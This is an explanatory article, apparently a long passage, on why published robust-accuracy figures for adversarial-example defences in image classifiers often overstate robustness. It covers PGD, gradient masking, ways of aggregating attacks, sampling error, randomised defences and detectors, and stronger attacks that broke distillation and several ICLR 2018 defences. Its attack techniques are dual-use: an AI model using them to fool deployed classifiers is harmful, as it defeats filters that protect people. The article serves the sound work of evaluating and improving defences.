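# How reliable are published robustness figures for deep learning defences?

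## Adversarial examples, defences and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. A defence is a model, or a component added to a model, that is meant to stay correct on such inputs. Researchers who propose a defence usually summarise its strength as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

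*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) introduced a defence that gives a classifier extra "dummy" classes, and a leading defence of this type scored 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the usual fixed set of attacks. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) then designed an attack specifically for defences with dummy classes, which cut that defence's robust accuracy to 29.52%. Many other published defences have been broken too, including over 30 by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, by his own count (Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*).

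### Images, logits and budgets

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is its prediction. Many of the figures in this field are measured on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 classifier receives 3,072 numbers and returns ten.

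Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the logits fit the right answer. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is calculated by converting the logits into probabilities that add up to one and taking minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. A model that gives the true class 90% has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of about 2.3. The training program adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker can use the same method with the weights held fixed to compute how the loss changes as each pixel changes.

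To make "slightly" precise, researchers measure the change to the image, δ, with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The limit on the norm is the perturbation budget, ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞ lets the attacker raise or lower all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps each, about 3% of the range. Under ℓ2, changing more values leaves less room to change each one. At ε = 0.5, a common ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 with values rescaled from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one colour value by half its range, or all of them by a little over 2 steps each.

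Small changes to a model's inputs can do damage because their effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε.

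Robustness tests are also meaningless above a certain perturbation budget. Carlini points out that at ε = 0.5 under ℓ∞, an attacker can turn every image the same solid grey, so no classifier can exceed the 10% accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes.

### The threat model and the number

The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies the attacker a defence is claimed to resist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a malware filter, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of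 at most 0.031 (8/255, rounded), against an attacker with full access to the model. Without such conditions, nobody could show the claim to be false. An attack that exceeds the stated budget does not break the defence, though it may still be informative.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is one minus the expected worst-case error over the permitted region:

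$$\text{robust accuracy} \;=\; 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

Here f is the classifier, x an image and y its true class. The bracket equals 1 if any permitted δ makes the prediction wrong and 0 if none does, and the expectation averages this over images.

The maximum is hard to compute. Each colour value has 17 possible settings (up to 8 steps down, up to 8 steps up, or no change), so a typical CIFAR-10 image has 17 to the power 3,072 permitted variants. Nobody can check them all, so researchers run an attack that searches for a variant the model misclassifies, and report the model's accuracy under that attack.

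### One step and many steps

The simplest such search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

In FGSM, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss L, then moves each value by the full ε in that direction. This takes one gradient computation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best attack.

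Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step moves a value more than ε from the original, projection moves it back to the limit. Attackers usually start PGD from a random point inside the permitted region and may restart it several times.

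An invented classifier with two pixels and two classes shows the difference. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, in steps out of 255, each between −8 and 8. Suppose the logit of the true class leads the other by

16 − 2a − b.

The unaltered image has a lead of 16, so the prediction is correct. Raising either pixel shrinks the lead and so raises the loss, so FGSM raises both pixels by 8. The lead becomes 16 − 16 − 8 = −8 and the prediction flips. Because this model is linear, FGSM finds the most damaging change allowed.

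Now bend the model a little, so that the lead is

16 − 2a − b + b²/4.

The slopes at the starting point are the same as before, so FGSM again jumps to (8, 8). The lead there is now +8, so the prediction does not change, and a tester who ran only FGSM would count this image as robust. PGD with steps of 2 first moves to (2, 2), where the lead is 11. The slope in b is zero at b = 2, so only a changes after that, and the lead falls to 7, then 3, then −1 at (8, 2), which changes the prediction. Another step would take a to 10, and the projection would return it to 8.

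Real networks show the same gap. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 intensity steps. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Only the effort put into the search differed, so each of these figures is an upper limit on the robust accuracy in the formula.

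### Families of defence

The network in that experiment came from adversarial training, which teaches a model to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a nested problem of choosing the weights that minimise the loss after an attacker has increased it as much as possible. This family of defences has the best record. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, write that all other defences supported only by experiments have eventually been broken. However, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. When *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture, the directly matched robust models were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

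Detection defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a second model that flags and rejects suspicious inputs. Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the image, for example by denoising it or passing it through a generative model. Randomised defences add noise or random transformations when the model runs, so the gradient an attacker computes on one run may be of little use on the next. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a randomised defence on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, well above the 27% to 64% of the robust models in *VanillaBench*, though the two sets of tests differ. Certified methods try to prove, for each image, that no permitted change alters the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds and the answer is right.

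### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they can only send the model inputs and look at its outputs, or build a substitute model, attack that, and try the resulting inputs on the original. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under 7-step PGD depended heavily on the attacker's access. It was 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when they used a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy, when they used a copy trained without adversarial examples.

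Security researchers assume that an attacker knows the design. Cryptographers still follow this rule, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, by treating the algorithm as public and only the key as secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise on every run meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the model's output does not, because anyone who knows roughly what the output should be can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

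An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is finalised and uses knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without one as of very limited use. Standard attacks with default settings were developed against older defences and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its robustness. One such reason is gradient masking, where the model's gradients become useless for finding adversarial examples, although these still exist.

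The dummy-class defence failed for a different reason. It pairs every real class with a dummy class, trains the model to classify adversarial images of cats, for example, as "dummy cat", and counts "dummy cat" as "cat". A standard attack pushes the logit for "cat" below some other logit. The easiest one to raise is the logit for "dummy cat", which leaves the final answer correct. The attack of Yu and colleagues lowers the logits for "cat" and "dummy cat" together, so that another real class gets the highest logit.

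### Whether small changes are the right test

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons to measure robustness. The first is security, since an attacker may gain from getting malware past a filter or a banned image past a moderation system. The second is finding rare failures, which matters even where there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search may find it. The third is measuring progress towards human abilities, because classifiers that match people on ordinary images can fall to chance accuracy or below after changes that would not fool a person.

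Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to the usual security argument for studying adversarial examples. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could only defeat by making an unnoticeable change to a given input, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Spammers create their images from scratch. People who illegally stream a boxing match can visibly crop the picture because their viewers will tolerate it. An attacker can also submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier.

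They also attacked another network from Mądry and colleagues, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Nobody had yet broken it within its ℓ∞ budget, but when they ignored that limit and changed the background as much as they liked, while leaving the digit readable, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the paper on one point. He thought errors on a standard test set were a poor guide to security, which depends more on whether an attacker can easily find an error and repeat it.

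Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners and concluded that research often assumes attackers have access to information that they seldom have in practice. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection.

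Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, concede that the small-norm threat model is highly limited, but defend it as the easy version of the problem. A model that resists small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes may still fail against realistic attackers, but one that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers who can make larger ones. The test can therefore rule out a defence, but it cannot show that a deployed system is safe.

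That reply is convincing about what attackers may change but weaker about what they know. A filter could fail every white-box test and never face an attacker who can see its gradients, so low robust accuracy does not predict break-ins. That objection is about how the figure is used, and whether the figure is correct is a separate question. A reported robust accuracy of 58.61% at ε = 8/255 against a fully informed attacker is a claim about every permitted change to the test images, so a single better attack can refute it.

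## Why attacks that fail can overstate robustness

An attack can fail on an image because the image has no adversarial examples or because the attack missed them. Both cases count as successes for the defence, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy for the tested images.

Proofs, by contrast, can understate robustness, since a failed proof may only mean that the method was too crude. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, a researcher proves robustness for 400 and an attack fools the model on 350 others. The remaining 250 are undecided, so the true figure lies between 40% and 65%. Papers without proofs can report only the upper end of such a range.

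In a robustness test, a bug in the attack code, too few attack steps or a lack of imagination all make the defence look better. Ordinary test accuracy does not have this bias. A tester draws images at random and counts the correct predictions. A small sample may give a figure that is too high or too low, but the average over many samples equals the true accuracy. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate average-case performance, but that this does not work for the worst case.

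### Obscurity to an attack

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this argument in formal terms. Their adversarial risk, L, is the expected loss under the worst permitted change to each input. The surrogate risk, L̂(f), is the expected loss under the changes that a particular attack f finds. No attack can do more damage than the worst permitted change, so the surrogate never exceeds the true risk. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

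$$\text{obscurity}(f) = L - \hat{L}(f) \ge 0$$

Search error is the amount by which the test overstates robust accuracy because the attack missed adversarial examples. If the loss only counts wrong answers, obscurity equals search error.

A researcher who adjusts a defence until an attack stops working has lowered L̂. The model may now have fewer adversarial examples, or this attack may just no longer find them. Hiding them from one known attack can be easy. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares doing so to repairing a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places by changing the shift to 14. The old decryption program stops working, but the cipher is no more secure than before.

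Obscurity is as hard to compute as the true risk, but a stronger attack reveals some of it. Uesato and colleagues reproduced several defences with attacks like those in the original papers, then tried attacks of their own:

| Defence | Test images and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purification with a generative model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% |
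| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |

ImageNet is a dataset of larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes. The denoising network had won a competition for defences, but its developers had generated their "white-box" attack images on the classifier without the denoiser, so there was no reason to expect those images to fool the two networks together. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the combination and reduced its accuracy to zero.

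They suggest that researchers ask, before running an attack, whether it would find adversarial examples if the model had them. The answer was plainly no for the denoiser, but they expected it to be yes for adversarial training, and checked. PGD left an adversarially trained network with 47% accuracy. An attack that estimates slopes by trying random changes, without using the model's gradients, left it with 51%. For only 0.2% of images, this attack succeeded where PGD had failed. They call this result "far from conclusive", which is fair, since it also comes from an attack that failed.

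### Where the error comes from

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the gap between ideal and measured robustness to three compromises. Researchers use a norm and a budget to define the allowed images, instead of including every image that looks the same to a person. They replace the count of wrong answers, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy. They then search for the maximum of that loss with an imperfect method such as PGD.

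The choice of loss can make an attack fail even if the search is perfect. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means the true class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is correct. A loss above 2.30 means the true class has less than 10%, so another class must have more and the prediction is wrong. Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong. If a change to the input leaves the true class with 11% and the other nine share the rest equally, the loss is 2.21 and the prediction is still correct. If another change leaves the true class with 49% and gives a single rival 51%, the loss is only 0.71 but the prediction is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first change, which leaves the prediction correct, over the second.

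Xia and colleagues found signs of this when they used PGD to attack a real network, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Some failed attacks raised the loss as much as successful ones, or more. In the ten failures with the largest rise, the model's confidence had spread over several classes, and no wrong class dominated. In these cases, which they call gradient traps, the gradients worked properly and led the attack to a high loss but not to a wrong answer.

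The attacker can avoid this error by maximising a different loss, the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. If any permitted change fools the model, the change that maximises this difference does too. PGD may still fail to find that maximum, so Xia and colleagues recommend trying several losses and search methods.

Attacks that change the norm or exceed the budget fall outside the stated threat model, so their success does not refute a paper's claim. Xia and colleagues still count these successes as evaluation error, and most of their headline result comes from them. For standard adversarial training, accuracy fell from 62.3% under ordinary PGD to 0.9% under all the attacks they tried. When they added only new losses and search methods and kept the original ℓ∞ budget (0.024, about 6/255), accuracy fell to 56.5%. It dropped to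 3.5% when they also allowed changes limited by the sum of all pixel changes. About six points of the fall were therefore search error in the original figure, and the rest came from attacks outside the original claim's narrow threat model.

### Combining several attacks

Researchers who run several attacks must decide how to combine the results. Take an invented test on ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly before anyone attacks it:

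| Attack | Images on which it fools the model | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 70% |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 50% |

The model's average accuracy across the three attacks is 60%, and its accuracy under C, the strongest single attack, is 50%. But an attacker can use a different attack on each image, and between them the three attacks fool the model on images 1 to 9. Accuracy under the worst attack for each image is therefore 10%.

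The definition of robust accuracy asks whether any permitted change fools the model, so only the 10% estimates it. Write c = 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under attack a, and c = 0 if not. With N images and K attacks, the three figures always stand in this order:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_a c_{i,a} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{i,a} \;\le\; \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{a}\sum_i c_{i,a}$$

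Adding an attack D that never fools the model also raises the average from 60% to 70%, even though the model is no more robust. The other two figures don't change. DEEPSEC, a platform that ran one set of attacks on many defences, nevertheless averaged over attacks. Even the 10% is only an upper limit on robustness, since an untried attack may fool the model on image 10.

The experiments of Xia and colleagues provide a real counterpart. Within the ℓ∞ budget, they combined 22 losses with five ways of generating the images, for 110 attacks on each of five networks. One network had standard adversarial training and the others had variants of it, known by their acronyms:

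| Training method | Clean accuracy | Average over attacks | Strongest single attack | Worst case per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.8% | 77.6% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| TRADES | 87.5% | 81.8% | 62.1% | 56.4% |
| BAT | 82.2% | 77.6% | 60.7% | 55.8% |
| IAAT | 87.1% | 81.8% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| CAT | 88.4% | 82.3% | 61.3% | 56.4% |

CAT beats standard adversarial training by 4.7 points when accuracy is averaged over the 110 attacks, but trails it by 0.1 points on the worst case per image. The averages largely track clean accuracy, as expected if many of the attacks did little damage. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image figure, although they observe that accuracy under the strongest single attack is often close to it. Here the two differed by four to six points.

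### Sampling error

Robustness figures also have the ordinary uncertainty of any survey. If a defence is right on a share p of N randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a measured 60%, this gives about ±3 points on 1,000 images and ±1 point on 10,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

Researchers often test slow defences on small samples. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. The researchers tested it on only 512 images because running AutoAttack against it took so long. For a measured accuracy of 60%, the 95% confidence interval with 512 images is ±4.2 points. They also ran older defences on a similar subset and compared the results with published figures for the full test sets. Most differed by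 less than 1.5 points. One of the larger gaps was 31.06% against 29.22%, a difference chance could easily produce.

Comparing two defences on the same images requires a paired comparison. Suppose defence P is right on 600 of 1,000 attacked images and defence Q on 570. If these were separate samples, the interval around the 3-point difference would be ±4.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But some images are hard for every model, and a sample with many of them lowers both scores. Pairing removes this shared variation by using only the images on which the defences disagree. If only P is right on 60 images and only Q on 30, the interval shrinks to about ±1.9 points and excludes zero.

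McNemar's test computes (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the two counts of disagreements. Counts of 60 and 30 give 30²/90 = 10, far above 3.84, the value that chance alone exceeds one time in twenty. Had the counts been 250 and 220, the difference would still be 3 points, but the result would be only 1.9. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applied the test to ten language models that had all received the same prompts. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) also favours paired analysis, because it removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

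None of this reduces search error. The dummy-class defence from the previous section scored 58.61% under AutoAttack. On 10,000 images, the 95% interval would run from 57.6% to 59.6%, yet a better attack reduced its accuracy to 29.52%. Testing more images gives a more precise estimate of accuracy only under the attack used. Pairing has the same limit, because P may beat Q convincingly on the same images only because the attack is better suited to breaking Q.

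### Repeated queries to a randomised defence

Unlike the models discussed so far, a randomised defence can give different answers to the same image, so its measured robustness depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose it classifies an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, with fresh randomness for every query. An attacker who submits the image ten times fails only if the defence is right every time. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

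An attacker can beat a randomised defence without using gradients, by resubmitting the same image until the classifier gets it wrong. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. They measured it by comparing randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers, with a version that reuses the same noise every time. Repeated attempts did not change the fixed version's accuracy, but they reduced the random version's accuracy to below that level, even with 100 noisy copies per vote.

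Average accuracy can hide a defence's weakness to repeated queries. A defence can score 90% because it is right nine times in ten on every image, or because it is always right on 90% of images and always wrong on the rest. If an attacker submits each image ten times and needs only one error, accuracy falls to about 35% in the first case but stays at 90% in the second. Testing each image once cannot distinguish the two. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticise tests of purification defences for relying on a single evaluation, which underestimates the risk from resubmission.

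Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. An attack might query a randomised defence at each of 100 steps and be counted as successful if any answer is wrong. If the defence is right 90% of the time, the attack would almost certainly be counted as successful even if its changes to the image did nothing.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, looked for this problem in DiffAttack, an attack on purification defences whose developers had reported that it left DiffPure with 46.88% accuracy. They saved the attacked images and tested them again with fresh randomness. Accuracy was 55.49% with one purification per image and 61.57% when they combined the results of 50. The original test may have used different images, which could account for part of the gap. Du and colleagues' own attack, which computes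 exact gradients through the whole purification process, lowered accuracy to 42.75% under the same 50-purification check. The original test therefore probably counted too many chance misclassifications as successful attacks and used an attack that was too weak.

Whether an attack that fails by chance should count in the defence's favour depends on the threat model. An attacker can keep retrying against a spam filter that anyone can query all day, but not against a system that locks them out after one failure. An accuracy figure for a randomised defence therefore means little unless the paper also states how many attempts the attacker gets. Results can also vary between runs of the same attack, so the number of test runs matters. When Du and colleagues ran the same attack three times on the same 60 images, with one purification each, they measured 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 purifications,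 the results ranged only from 55.0% to 58.3%.

### Defences that may refuse to answer

A detector that rejects every image never misclassifies an adversarial example. If rejections count as successes and the test includes only attacked images, the detector scores 100%.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a definition that closes this loophole. A detector is robust on an image only if it accepts the unaltered version and classifies it correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every permitted variant. Many papers report separate error rates instead, and these give a rough conversion:

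robust error ≤ false rejections + missed attacks + clean error

Tramèr applies this to a CIFAR-10 detector tested against ℓ2 changes of up to 4. The detector missed at most 19% of attacked images, which alone suggests 81% robustness. But it also rejected up to 20% of unaltered images, and the classifier mislabelled 5% of them. These rates add up to at most 44%, so the reported results imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The implied figure could be higher, because the sum may count some images twice. True robust accuracy could also be far below the implied figure, because the 19% depends on the attack that the developers used.

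A stricter detection threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary images, so Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve that covers the whole range of thresholds. Rejecting an attacked image can also be unnecessary. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models classify more than half of adversarial inputs correctly, and argues that a system should reject inputs it is likely to misclassify, whether or not someone has tampered with them.

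Even accurately reported results can overstate robustness if the attack is weak. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that rejects images to which a generative model assigns a low probability. It caught 99.7% of the adversarial images made by PGD while rejecting only 1% of ordinary images. When they changed the attack to seek both a wrong answer and a high probability, the detector caught none of the adversarial images at the same 1% rejection rate for ordinary ones.

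Tramèr also found a way to question a detection result without designing a new attack. If a detector is robust to changes of size ε, anyone could use it to build a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2. When the detector accepts an altered image, the classifier uses the detector's answer. When the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and uses the answer for that image. The search always succeeds, because the original image is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so the detector's answer for it is correct.

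Such a classifier would be far too slow to run, but it lets researchers compare claims about detectors with results for classifiers, which have been tested more thoroughly. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best then known. The detector with an implied 56% at ε = 4 was one of them, since the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10% at ε = 2. A slow search may add that much robustness, but Tramèr knew of no evidence for this and thought it more likely that a stronger attack would break the detector.

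## Published defences attacked again, 2016 to 2020

To settle such suspicions, four studies between 2016 and 2020 built stronger attacks against 33 published defences. Carlini took part in all four studies.

### Defensive distillation

The first study concerned a single defence. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed making a classifier robust by training it twice. The method alters the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which converts the logits z into probabilities. It divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature:

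$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a temperature such as 100 and uses its probabilities to label the training images. They train a second network on those labels at the same temperature, then set the temperature back to 1 before using the network. An existing attack that changes a few pixels at a time succeeded against the second network less than 0.5% of the time on MNIST and less than 5% on CIFAR-10.

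Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, investigated why the attack failed. Because training divides the logits by 100, the second network learns logits roughly 100 times larger than usual, which make it extremely confident at T = 1. When the true class has a logit lead of 5 over a rival, the rival still gets a probability of about 0.7%, but with a lead of 500 it gets about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer stores as zero. Small changes to the image leave that zero unchanged, so the gradient of the probabilities doesn't show an attack how to change the image.

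As first published, the attack used the logits instead and had a different flaw. It gave equal weight to changes in every logit, so it could reject a useful pixel because changing it also raised the logit of a class the network would not have chosen anyway. Distillation magnified this flaw. Carlini and Wagner fixed it mainly by dividing the logits by T before computing the probabilities, which returns the gradients to a normal size without changing the order of the classes. This change and two smaller ones raised the attack's success rate on MNIST from 0.45% to 96.4%, with an average of 4.7% of the pixels changed. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no protection.

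That same month, two of the defence's developers, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), reported in a note, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, that distillation also cut the success rate of FGSM from 88% to under 1.5%. But FGSM also relies on the gradients that distillation flattens, so this did not answer the criticism. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presented three more attacks, each for a different norm, which always succeeded on distilled networks. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and named gradient masking as one cause. They proposed a variant with an extra class for inputs that make the network uncertain, and called their tests of it preliminary.

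### Ten detectors

In their next study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors in the first seven papers that proposed ways to detect adversarial examples. They ran the tests with an attacker who did not know that the detector existed, one who knew its design but not its weights, and one who knew everything about it.

Six of the ten did much worse than expected even against the ignorant attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, a network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of the images made by older attacks. It caught 81% of those made by the stronger attack, but also wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images.

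To fool a classifier and a detector together, they merged the two into one function. They gave a ten-class classifier an eleventh class, "adversarial", with the logit

$$(D(x)+1)\cdot\max_i Z_i(x)$$

Here Z_i are the ordinary logits and D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. As long as the highest ordinary logit is positive, the eleventh class has the highest logit overall exactly when the detector rejects the image. An attack that produces a wrong label among the first ten classes has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector.

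For each detector, Carlini and Wagner measured how far they had to move an image, in ℓ2 distance, to get the wrong answer they wanted:

| Detector | Dataset | Older attacks detected | Average change needed without it | Average change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | nearly 100% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | nearly 100% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
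| Separate network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement between random versions of the network | MNIST | 96% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Some relied on quirks of the dataset. One used a statistical difference between real and adversarial MNIST digits that came from the border pixels, which are almost always black in the original images and which ordinary attacks alter. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

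The last detector in the table classifies each image many times, with random parts of the network switched off, and rejects it if the answers vary too much. The eleventh-class attack failed against it, and the detector still caught 60% of adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to badly scaled gradients and wrote a different loss, which averaged over many random versions of the network. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, so if they had stopped at their first attempt, they too would have published a figure that was much too high. On CIFAR-10 the new attack had to change images about five times as much as without the detector, though the changes were still invisible. They called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

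### Three ways to spoil a gradient

By 2018, most researchers who proposed a defence tested it with many-step attacks such as PGD. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The ℓ∞ results below are for changes of up to 0.031, or 8/255.

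| Defence | Dataset and norm | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (purification) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 46% | 9% |
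| Defense-GAN (purification) | MNIST, ℓ2 | over 95% | 55% |

Of the other two, a defence that randomly drops neurons fell to 0% accuracy, and a detector that measures distances between an image and its neighbours fell to 5%. The detector's developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged.

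Athalye and colleagues got round such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). To compute a gradient, a program first runs the network forwards from image to loss, then works backwards through the layers and multiplies their slopes. BPDA runs the real defence on the way forwards but, on the way back, replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. If a layer g returns something close to its input, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which has a slope of 1:

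$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Take an invented defence that rounds a pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying it. The pixel starts at 100, the attacker may change it by up to 8, and the true class leads by

103 − g(x),

where g(x) is the rounded value. At the start the lead is 3. The rounding layer is flat on either side of 100, so its slope is zero. Multiplying by zero makes the whole gradient zero, and PGD never moves.

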